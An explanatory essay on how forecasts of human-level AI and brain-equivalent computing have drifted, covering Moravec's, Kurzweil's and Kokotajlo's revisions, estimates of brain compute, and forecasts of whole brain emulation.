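# Drift in forecasts of human-level AI and brain-equivalent computing

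## What does it mean for a forecast to drift?

Since the 1950s researchers have forecast when machines will match human intelligence, and have revised those forecasts many times. Some predict the date directly, while others estimate how much computing power would match the human brain and then predict when a machine that powerful will become affordable. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, listed his own successive forecasts. In 1974 he thought the requirement was about a trillion operations per second and that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could succeed in about ten years. By the 1990s he had raised the requirement to a hundred trillion and moved the date to about 2030.

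Moravec had moved his date later and raised his estimate of the computing needed to match the brain a hundredfold. He had also changed the question, because the machine of 1974 would have cost a few billion dollars and the one of 2030 about $1,000. Drift is a run of revisions in one direction, and upward drift means later dates or a larger estimated requirement. To tell whether a forecast has drifted, we need to know which quantity moved and whether the forecaster was still forecasting the same event.

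### Dates, distances and odds

An arrival date is the date on which a forecaster expects machines to reach a stated milestone. The forecast distance is the number of years between the day of the forecast and that date. For example, a forecast made in January 2027 that a machine will do some job by January 2037 has a distance of ten years. The milestone definition is the written test for whether machines have reached the milestone, and many forecasts lack one.

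Careful forecasters rarely commit to a single date. They spread their odds over many years, and the "date" that gets into print is a summary of the spread. Suppose that in January 2027 a forecaster holds these invented odds:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0% | 0% |
| 2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2029 | 20% | 30% |
| 2030 | 15% | 45% |
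| 2031 | 10% | 55% |
| 2032 | 10% | 65% |
| Later, or never | 35%, no single year above 5% | |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2029. The median, the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival, is in the middle of 2031. Both summarize the same belief, but they are two years apart because the probability distribution has a long tail of later dates.

The median and mode can also move separately. If the forecaster reads discouraging news and shifts ten percentage points of probability from 2030 into the thin tail after 2032, the median moves a year later, to the middle of 2032, while the mode stays at 2029.

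Something like this happened with *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's mode (and "because it would be annoying to change"). Nine months later, several newspapers reported that the authors had pushed their date back. They had, but by less than it seemed. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the articles compared the old mode with newer figures of a different kind, some of them medians. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at human level across most cognitive work) had moved from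 2028 to the end of 2030. Measuring from the 2027 mode instead adds a year to the shift that doesn't reflect any change in his views.

Forecasters who use a simulation can also go wrong by setting every input to its median and treating the resulting date as the median of the whole forecast. The two dates may differ. Suppose a milestone needs two independent breakthroughs, each with an even chance of coming within ten years. With both inputs at their medians, the model gives ten years, but the chance of having both breakthroughs by then is one in four. The AI Futures Project reports the date from median inputs separately from its forecast medians, so anyone comparing two of its forecasts has to check which kind of date each one gives.

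### A later date, a constant distance, a larger requirement

In the simplest sense, a forecast drifts when its predicted date moves later. For example, a forecaster might predict in 2010 that the milestone will arrive in 2040, then predict in 2020 that it will arrive in 2045. The date has moved back five years, but the expected wait has shrunk from thirty years to twenty-five, so the forecaster still thinks the milestone is getting closer, at half the rate that time is passing. A rational forecaster should move the date back somewhat when early years pass without the milestone.

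A constant distance is a more severe form of drift. A forecaster who says "twenty years" in 2000, 2010 and 2020 moves the arrival date from 2020 to 2030 to 2040. If *t* is the date of the forecast, *D* the distance and *A* the arrival date, then *A* = *t* + *D*, so when *D* stays at 20, *A* rises by one year for every year that passes. More generally, the distance changes each year by the yearly slip in *A* minus one year. The distance shrinks if the arrival date slips by half a year per year, stays the same if it slips by one year, and grows if it slips by more.

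This is the pattern behind the joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts in 2016 for the funder Open Philanthropy, judged by eye from a chart of published predictions that the median had moved out by about one year per calendar year. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND describe a "moving horizon" of roughly 15 to 25 years, but add that the finding rests on a limited dataset. Both findings pool forecasts from different people, so they could show drift even if no individual had revised a forecast. For example, if every newcomer to the subject said "twenty years" once and never made another forecast, the group's forecast would always be twenty years away.

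The last sense involves no date. A forecast drifts in this sense when its estimate of the brain's computing power changes, for example from 10^13 operations per second to 10^14. Converting this change into a delay requires a rate of hardware progress. A tenfold rise takes 3.3 doublings, which is about six and a half years if the computing that a fixed sum buys doubles every two years, or a little over three if it doubles every year. But the delay may never appear in the forecast date. Between the 1980s and the 1990s, Moravec raised the requirement tenfold and cut the permitted price of the machine tenfold, yet his date moved only from "2020 or 2030" to about 2030, because new data showed computing costs falling faster than before.

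Forecasts do not always drift upward, and even one person's revisions can go in both directions. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from around 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022, then moved later, to the end of 2030, by January 2026. But in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his date for a related milestone, an AI that can replace a company's software engineers, moved more than a year earlier. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows things down. They were not alone in having underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected less progress than occurred. Mostly only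 the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly.

### Milestones that get confused

Moravec introduced the 2004 list as a history of anticipations about "human level robotic intelligence", but its dates are for hardware. Moravec expected intelligence itself to take longer. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected machines running at 100 trillion instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, about twenty years after the 2030 date for a personal computer with that much power. Anyone comparing the two dates without their milestones could wrongly conclude that the forecast had slipped by twenty years.

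**Brain-equivalent hardware** is a computer that matches someone's estimate of the computing speed the brain needs, usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. The Fugaku supercomputer already ran at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s at that time, some four hundred times as fast. By that estimate, brain-equivalent hardware already existed, although no one had human-level AI.

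Brain-equivalent hardware still needs software, which someone has to write or train. Training a system means running it many times (DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero trained on about five million games of Go), so creating a system can take far more computing than running it. The word "equivalent" is also ambiguous. Carlsmith compares the brain to an old steel bridge. We can work out how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge over the same river, but we can't say how many bricks are equivalent to the steel bridge until we specify what has to match.

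**Whole brain emulation** is narrower. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. It distinguishes this from simulation in the loose sense, which only has to reproduce outward results, while an emulation must also reproduce the internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would have the memory or would report that it was gone.

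Emulating a brain takes more than fast hardware. Large clusters of graphics processors can already run simplified simulations that approach the scale of a human brain, as Zanichelli and colleagues report, but researchers lack the data to make such a model resemble any actual brain, and they do not know which biological details it must include. No method can yet record single spikes from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. However, emulation may not require a theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that a complete list of the brain's parts, plus the local rules by which each part changes state, would be enough. An emulation forecast is therefore largely a forecast of progress in microscopy and neuroscience, and setbacks in those fields are weak evidence about when engineers will build a capable machine by other means.

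**High-level machine intelligence** (HLMI) is defined only by what machines can do. In surveys by the research group AI Impacts, it means that unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", whether or not anyone adopts them. This definition would exclude an early emulation, which might be slow, very expensive and no more skilled than the person scanned. It also doesn't specify the machine's design, so HLMI might need much less computing than the brain, or much more.

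Other authors use "HLMI" for a lower bar. Muehlhauser started from an older definition, under which machines need only carry out most human professions as well as a typical human, and made it more precise. His version requires machines to perform 95% of listed occupations as well as the median worker, after at most six months of training and at up to 10,000 times the worker's cost. A machine that cost 10,000 times as much as a worker could pass this test but would miss the AI Impacts cost requirement by a factor of 10,000.

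Small changes of wording can matter as much as real changes of milestone. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers about HLMI and also about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. The aggregate forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, the two events ought to arrive close together. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers are 69 years apart, but they suspect a framing effect. Respondents may also have read the second question as one about adoption. The form of the question mattered even when the definition of HLMI stayed the same. The 50% point was 17 years away when respondents named a year for each probability, and 34 years away when they named a probability for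 each year. Comparing surveys therefore requires both the definition and the form of the question to match.

**AGI** is the loosest of these terms. Sarma and colleagues treat it as a family of definitions: doing most economically valuable work, matching a well-educated adult across the main cognitive abilities, and outperforming the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. They also distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it visibly affects the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

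*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares two forecasts to show how much the definition of AGI can affect the predicted date. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" but does not define the term, so there is no agreed way to score the prediction. A panel of experts and experienced forecasters gave a median of 2050, under a definition of AGI as AI that beats top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the human cost. Nobody can say how much of the 23-year gap is disagreement about the world rather than about definitions.

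Even a single forecaster's record can combine forecasts of different milestones. By its own account, the AI Futures Project reconstructed Kokotajlo's AGI medians from old statements. It extrapolated the 2018 median from a 30% chance of human–machine parity by 2040, based the November 2020 median on a remark about when a "point of no return" would arrive, and based the November 2023 median on an estimate of when AI could do nearly all remote jobs. Such differences could explain a move of a year or two, but probably not the move from about 2070 to 2027.

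## How have estimates of the brain's computing power changed?

Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain rose a hundredfold between the 1970s and the 1990s and then stopped rising. His 2004 list records this change, but he wrote it looking back over thirty years, and it does not always agree with what he had published. The table gives both versions. All dates in the table are for hardware.

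| Period | Operations per second | Budget and date he recalled in 2004 | Budget and date he published at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1976 | 10^12 | A few billion dollars, about 1984 | $1 million, about 1986 |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, about 20 years away | $10 million, by about 2000 |
| 1985–1988 | 10^13 | $10,000, 2020 or 2030 | $10 million before 2010, $1,000 by 2030 |
| 1990s | 10^14 | $1,000, about 2030 | $1,000, in the 2020s |
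| 2008 | 10^14 | None (the list ends in 2004) | A home computer, 20 or 30 years away |

### What Moravec published

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Moravec compared the brain with the PDP-10, a computer common in AI laboratories that ran about a million instructions per second. He concluded that matching a brain would take about a million PDP-10s, or 10^12 operations per second. That figure agrees with the later list, but the budget differs. A machine a little weaker than a PDP-10 then cost about $1,000 in bulk, so a million of them would have cost about $1 billion. Moravec expected the price to fall a thousandfold in ten years, to $1 million, because cheap processors were about to go into stoves, washing machines and cars. The hundredfold fall per decade that he remembered in 2004 was the slower past trend.

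In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), Moravec was more cautious. He still expected enough computing power within a decade "at great cost", but he put the $10 million machine about twenty years away. He also predicted "truly smart machines" by 2010, based on an analogy with evolution rather than on hardware prices. Roughly 300 million years passed between the first neurons and worms, another 300 million between worms and simple vertebrates, and another 300 million between simple vertebrates and humans. Engineers had electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and, he thought, semi-intelligent machines by 1980, so the next thirty-year step would end in 2010.

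Accounts of Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* also mention 2010, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay against forecasting AI from biology, has an imaginary Moravec predict strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". In the comments below the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano traced this to a sentence in the book about hardware. In that sentence, Moravec predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach ten trillion operations per second before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Another commenter pointed to the book's phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means about 2028. The 2010 date therefore does come from the book, but it refers to the supercomputer. Because the same sentence already uses a $1,000 personal computer, the cut from $10,000 to $1,000 that Moravec remembered making in the 1990s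 does not appear in print.

After that, Moravec's dates for intelligence itself barely moved. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he expected robots with most human abilities between 2030 and 2040. A 1995 *Wired* interview, listed in Elon University's archive of predictions, gives 2040 for robots as smart as people. *Robot* (1999) and the text of *Rise of the Robots* give the same year, although the subtitle of *Rise of the Robots* says 2050. Almost all of the upward drift happened between 1978 and 1991. From 1995 to 2008 the predicted date stayed at 2040, so it went from 45 years away to 32.

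Moravec's hardware forecast barely changed between 1999 and 2008, but Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, misread him as having "lengthened" it to 20 or 30 years by 2009. The 2009 web page reprints a 2008 article, which Moravec adapted from one he published in December 1999. Counting from the year of writing, the 1999 article's 30 or 40 years gives 2029 to 2039, and the 2008 article's 20 or 30 years gives 2028 to 2038. If he lengthened the forecast at all, he did it between March 1998, when he wrote "the 2020s", and the end of 1999.

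The estimates of the computing power robots would need did grow between the two versions. The estimate for a robot with the mind of a guppy rose from one billion instructions per second in 1999 to ten billion in 2008. The estimate for the lizard-like robot due "by 2010" rose from five billion to twenty billion, though the date stayed the same and was only two years away in 2008.

### From the retina to the whole brain

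Moravec's later figures rest on a comparison between the retina and computer-vision programs. The retina is a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and scientists have a fairly good idea of what it computes, which they can't say for most of the brain. The argument in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998) runs as follows:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each carries a signal about an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image.
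2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement in one patch, so a full image takes 100 million.
3. The retina processes about ten images per second. Matching it therefore takes a billion instructions per second.
4. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec used the same figure of a billion for the retina in the 1980s, but he first scaled it up to the whole brain by the number of neurons, which gave a ratio of about 10,000 and a total of 10^13. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the total rose to 10^14. (Scaling by weight, as he did in 1999, gives a ratio of 75,000, which rounds to the same total.) The tenfold rise came from the change in scaling method, not from a discovery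 that the brain does more than people had thought.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote *Whole Brain Emulation*, argued against using volume to scale up from the retina to the brain, because their tissue is so different. By neuron count, he said, the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the retina. He concluded that Moravec's total might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but a smaller ratio would mean it was too large. Moravec replied that evolution can make one big neuron as easily as two small ones, with the same materials and energy, so it should maximise computation per unit of volume. He accepted that the retina may be atypical because it has to be thin and transparent, but he didn't know whether this had raised or lowered its computation per unit of volume.

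Sandberg also offered an estimate not based on the retina. He assumed that the outer layer of the brain has about 10^8 columns of neurons, each linked to 1% of the others, which makes 10^14 links. At 100 spikes (electrical pulses) per second along each link and one instruction per spike, the total is 10^16 instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec objected that counting switching events is a poor way to measure computation, since what matters is the result and "not the fuss in doing it". His own estimate from the 1970s had relied partly on such a count, with 40 billion neurons each switching up to a thousand times a second.

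Moravec's one outside check on his estimate was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue applied about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second to chess, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec argued that Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so Deep Blue's win supported his estimate. I don't think this adds much support, since a third or a three-hundredth would have been about as plausible.

 

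Carlsmith reexamined the retina method in 2020 and found it far less certain. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina can anticipate movement, signal that something expected is missing, and adapt to changes in light. Neural networks trained to predict the retina's output suggest 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure, though Carlsmith was very unsure of these numbers and suspected that the networks use more computing than the task needs. Scaling up from the retina to the brain is just as uncertain, because the brain is between 10^3 and 10^6 times the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses (the connections between neurons) or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's retina figure gives 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and scaling up the neural network figures gives 10^16 to 10^20.

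### Turning a requirement into a date

A requirement becomes a date by way of a short formula:

*years to wait* = log(*R* / *C*) / log(*g*)

Here *R* is the computing required, *C* is the computing that the chosen budget buys now, and *g* is the factor by which that amount grows each year. After *T* years the budget buys *C* × *g*^*T*, and the formula gives the *T* at which this equals *R*.

The date when computers match the brain depends heavily on the hardware budget assumed. According to Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. If computing power doubles every year, supercomputers reach Moravec's brain estimate of 10^14 in six years. Personal computers, which ran at about 10^8 in 1997, take twenty years to reach the same estimate, fourteen years longer than supercomputers.

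In the 1998 exchange, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether the field would progress faster if it gave supercomputers to a few researchers and fired the rest. Moravec answered with a similar calculation. A thousand researchers with an ordinary workstation each would have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers with a $10 million machine each would have it in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, so he did not think the money should be concentrated on so few.

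### Dividing up Moravec's slip

Moravec never worked out how much of the slip in his forecast came from the brain estimate and how much from the budget, so the following split is a new calculation from the figures he recalled. If the cost of computing falls 100-fold per decade, each tenfold drop takes five years.

| Change | Size | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement, from 10^12 to 10^14 | 100-fold | 10 years |
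| Budget, from about $3 billion to $1,000 | 3-million-fold | 32 years |
| Total | | 42 years |

The two changes account for nearly all of the 46-year shift in the date, from about 1984 to about 2030. The change in budget makes up about three quarters of their combined delay. This share doesn't depend on how fast prices fall, because a different rate would lengthen or shorten both delays by the same proportion.

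This explanation depends on Moravec's memory. His 1976 paper uses a budget of $1 million, so the cut to $1,000 is only a thousandfold and adds 15 years. The larger computing requirement still adds 10. Moravec also expected prices to fall a thousandfold within the decade, when the trend was a hundredfold, which adds another 5. Together these account for 30 of the roughly 39 years between 1986 and the mid-2020s. Slower hardware progress probably explains much of the rest, since Moravec's later data show computing power doubling every two years in the 1970s, or about 32-fold per decade. On these figures, the budget is still the largest single cause of the slip but no longer accounts for most of it.

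AI researchers moved to cheaper computers partly because their funding fell. In *Power and Presence* (1998), Moravec described them using $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s and personal computers by the 1990s. The price of computing power fell about as fast as budgets, so a typical AI program had the same million instructions per second in 1990 as in 1960.

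The final figure of $1,000 was roughly the price at which Moravec thought a human-like machine would become cheaper than a person, and so worth building. Grace found this hard to follow, because a $1,000 computer that works forty hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, and a human-level worker earns several hundred times that. Grace expected someone to build the machine by the time it cost $1 million, if not sooner, which brings the date forward by a little over a decade. The objection seems right to the extent that hardware is what holds AI back. By Grace's prices, hardware matching Moravec's estimate already cost about $3 an hour in 2015.

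The 1998 prediction has held up well as a hardware forecast. Carlsmith reports that a V100 graphics processor cost about $10,000 in 2020 and could perform up to 10^14 FLOP/s. That is the computing power Moravec said was required, at ten times his price. If prices halve every one to two years, a tenfold fall would take three to seven years.

### Did other estimates rise too?

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, estimated a price instead of a speed. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain would cost about $10 million, and that the price would halve about every four years. In an afterthought to the same paper, he wrote that the $10 million might be 3 to 10 times too low, so his estimate was already drifting upward before publication. At his rate of price decline, that correction delays the machine by 6 to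 13 years at any given price. Without the correction, his figures imply a $1,000 machine in about 2038. In 1988, Moravec thought $10 million would not buy enough computing for perhaps another twenty years, but he expected prices to fall much faster, and so arrived at 2030 for a $1,000 machine.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that 10^16 calculations per second would be enough for a functional emulation of human intelligence. J. Storrs Hall reached the same figure in *HEPP*, a 2009 Foresight Institute article on "human equivalent processing power" that quotes his 2007 book *Beyond AI*. Hall multiplied up to 10^11 neurons by up to 10^4 connections each and up to 100 firings per second to get 10^17, then divided by ten because all three inputs were upper limits.

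Carlsmith's main method also counts signals between neurons, but it uses a much lower firing rate. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals across synapses each second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which also covers simple models of neuron firing. Learning might add to this, but Carlsmith thinks it plausibly fits within the same range. Respectable arguments also support estimates outside that range. One very detailed model of a single neuron could imply 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain, while noise and redundancy among neurons could mean that less than 10^13 is enough. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more convincing, and gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

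| Estimate | Operations per second | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | 10^12 | Vision programs and neuron switching |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | Retina, scaled by neuron count |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Retina, scaled by volume |
| Sandberg, 1998 | 10^16 | Spikes between columns of neurons |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | Functional emulation of human intelligence |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^15 (range 10^13 to 10^17) | Signals across synapses |

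The estimates rise until 1998 and then level off or fall slightly, but they are thin evidence about a whole field because half the rows are Moravec's and the units differ. By the conversion Grace used, his 10^14 instructions per second correspond to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Still, Moravec's estimate seems to have drifted upward while the field's did not, at least over the last quarter-century. One reason may be that later corrections partly offset each other. Moravec's 1976 count treated each neuron as a single switch that could change a thousand times a second. Later authors raised the total by adding thousands of connections per neuron, and Carlsmith lowered it by cutting the firing rate by a factor of a thousand or more. Figures of 10^18 and above also appear in the literature, but mostly for detailed emulation.

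Some researchers have also always thought the requirement was low. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford, replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, and that a billion times the power might not be enough with the ideas of the day. Moravec suspected that concerns about money partly influenced such views. He wrote in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976) that researchers avoided the subject for fear that AI would look impractical and lose its funding.

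Thirty years later, according to Hall, Marvin Minsky still insisted that existing computers were enough. Hall translated this into 10^11 operations per second, the speed of a top personal computer in 2007. McCarthy's version of the claim, applied to a PDP-10, comes to 10^6 operations per second. The apparent requirement rose 100,000-fold between the two estimates only because computers had become faster.

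### Why Kurzweil's 2029 stayed fixed

Hall remarks that Kurzweil has consistently given 2029 as the year for truly human-level machines. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's processing power by around 2020, but kept 2029 as the date for the software. If computing power doubles every one to two years, the nine years between those dates would have let him raise his estimate of the processing power required by a factor of roughly 20 to 500 without the hardware arriving after 2029.

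Kurzweil also started from a high requirement, a hundred times Moravec's figure of the 1990s, which Hall treats as "the conservative baseline". Moravec assumed that better algorithms could skip much of the brain's work, so his estimate had more room to rise. Kurzweil priced his machine at $1,000, so his forecast had no further fall in budget like the ones that had moved Moravec's date in earlier decades.

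Kurzweil's hardware forecast seems to have failed. At the V100's price, $1,000 bought about 10^13 FLOP/s in 2020, a thousandth of his 10^16. Closing that gap would take ten years if computing power per dollar doubled every year, or twenty if it doubled every two years. If Kurzweil had tied the arrival of human-level AI to the $1,000 machine, as Moravec did, his date would have moved to between 2030 and 2040.

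## Have forecasts of whole brain emulation slipped?

Unlike the machines that Moravec and Kurzweil forecast, a whole brain emulation has to copy a particular brain. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom list three requirements:

1. Scanning: technicians preserve a brain, slice it very thinly and image every slice in enough detail to see single synapses.
2. Interpretation: software traces each neuron through the images, finds its connections and estimates how each part responds to signals.
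3. Simulation: a computer runs the resulting model, connected to a simulated body and surroundings.

The size of all three jobs depends on how much detail an emulation must copy, which nobody knows. Someone emulating an old computer can ignore the voltages inside its chips, because only the bits matter. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, meaning that above a certain level, a system's behaviour no longer depends on the finer details. Turbulent fluids have no such level, and if brains have none either, emulation is infeasible.

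At a workshop in Oxford in 2007, Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled the experts present on how much detail a brain emulation would need. Most chose one of three levels, which the next table describes. Two thought that a coarser model might be enough, and two thought that early emulations might have to track the states of protein complexes.

### The dates in the 2008 roadmap

For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to run a human brain at its natural speed. They then worked out when $1 million would buy that much computing power, using one price trend for ordinary computers and another for supercomputers.

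| Level of detail | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Date, commodity trend | Date, supercomputer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | When neurons fire, and the state of each synapse | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | Also ion channels and currents in each small compartment of a neuron | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| Metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |

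The roadmap lists 10^15 connections for the spiking network, with ten operations per update and a thousand updates per second. These multiply to 10^19 FLOP/s, ten times the roadmap's printed total. Using 10^19 would make the first row's dates about four to six years later. The second figure assumes 10^15 compartments, each needing a thousand operations ten thousand times a second. The third assumes the same number of operations per second for each of 10^18 chemical quantities.

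Going from the first level to the third delays the machine by 45 years on the commodity trend, where computing per dollar grows tenfold every 6.4 years, and by 25 years on the supercomputer trend, where a tenfold gain takes 3.7 years. Raising the budget from $1 million to $1 billion has a smaller effect, bringing the dates forward by 19 years on the commodity trend and 11 years on the supercomputer trend.

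Only the 2019 date has passed, and $1 million did not buy nearly enough computing power by then. At the price of the V100 graphics processor, $1 million bought chips with about 10^16 FLOP/s in 2020, a hundredth of what the simplest level needs. However, the supercomputer dates seem to start from Roadrunner, the fastest machine of 2008, which cost far more than $1 million. As a forecast for the fastest supercomputer, 2019 was nearly right, since Fugaku had reached about 40% of the roadmap's 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020. The commodity forecast was too cautious, because its trend implied that $1 million would not buy 10^16 FLOP/s until about 2029.

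In 2015, Grace used newer prices to recalculate when an hour of the necessary computing would cost $100. The results for the three levels were 2027, 2043 and 2055, each of which falls between the roadmap's two dates.

The estimated computing requirement has not clearly risen either. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), gives about 10^19 FLOP/s for a human-scale simulation. But the full report gives a much lower figure for the mouse than the summary does, and scaling that figure up by neuron count gives roughly 10^17 for a human. The roadmap's estimate of 10^18 for a spiking network is between these two human figures.

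All these dates are for hardware. Sandberg and Bostrom gave only a rough forecast for emulation itself. They concluded that if emulation needs no more detail than electrophysiology, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one to two decades earlier. They thought the most likely limits on large-scale simulations were computing power and funding for scanning facilities.

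### Why a map is not enough

By 2025 the diagnosis had changed, with Zanichelli and colleagues concluding that the bottleneck is data, "not hardware or algorithms". For example, the roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, yet biologists worked for fifteen years on its wiring diagram before publishing it in 1986. Computers could easily handle a network that small by 2008, when Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to immediately attempting to emulate an invertebrate.

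Nobody has yet emulated the worm, though Zanichelli and colleagues describe several attempts. OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl, but it can't yet learn or follow a chemical trail. Its neurons send signals to its body but receive none back. Nemaload, which ran from 2011 to 2013, planned to use light to control neurons, but the technology was too immature. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, reproduces simple sensing and a realistic zigzag crawl.

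The wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly or quickly they affect each other. OpenWorm's developers had electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels and had to infer the rest from other species. The diagram also misses some signals that travel outside the synapses. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues report, researchers activated neurons with light and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Because of these missing signals, activity often spread differently from what researchers would expect from the wiring. Researchers therefore had the worm's wiring diagram and enough computing power, but still lacked the interpretation needed to emulate it.

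Researchers have made more progress with the fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. They have mapped one female brain and one male central nervous system, fully checked both maps, and used fly wiring data to build models of the entire brain. These models correctly predict how neurons respond and what some circuits do in feeding and grooming. The models are still not emulations, partly because models of this kind mostly leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits behave.

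Mammals are much further off. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole, and current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres. Researchers have also imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex, but have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human's 86 billion would cost nearly $9 trillion. Most of the money has gone to checking the images rather than taking them. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research funder, that a complete mouse map would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the software's tracing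 errors.

The estimated cost of checking may already be out of date. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the latest AI tracing methods make at least ten times fewer errors of the most important kinds, so checking a cubic millimetre now costs about as much as imaging it. If the same held for a whole mouse brain, the total cost would drop from billions of dollars to hundreds of millions.

Cheaper tracing wouldn't reveal how the traced neurons behave. A microscope can spend years scanning dead tissue, but recording every neuron in a living mammal will probably remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning the rules that link structure to function in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both, and applying them to maps of larger brains. Nobody has yet shown that this works, so interpreting the maps is now the main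 constraint. Scanning is second, because of its cost at mammalian scale. In simulation, the remaining hardware problems are mostly memory and the speed of connections between processors.

### Markram's ten years

The best-known promises came from Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne who started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to build a biologically detailed model of the brain.

| Year | Forecast | Implied date |
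|---|---|---|
| 2006 | "may not be completed in our lifetime" | None |
| 2008 | A complete human brain model in ten years or less | 2018 or earlier |
| 2009 | A human brain within ten years | 2019 |
| 2013–14 | A cellular-level human brain simulation within a decade | About 2023 |
| By 2021 | Blue Brain's revised end-point | 2050 |

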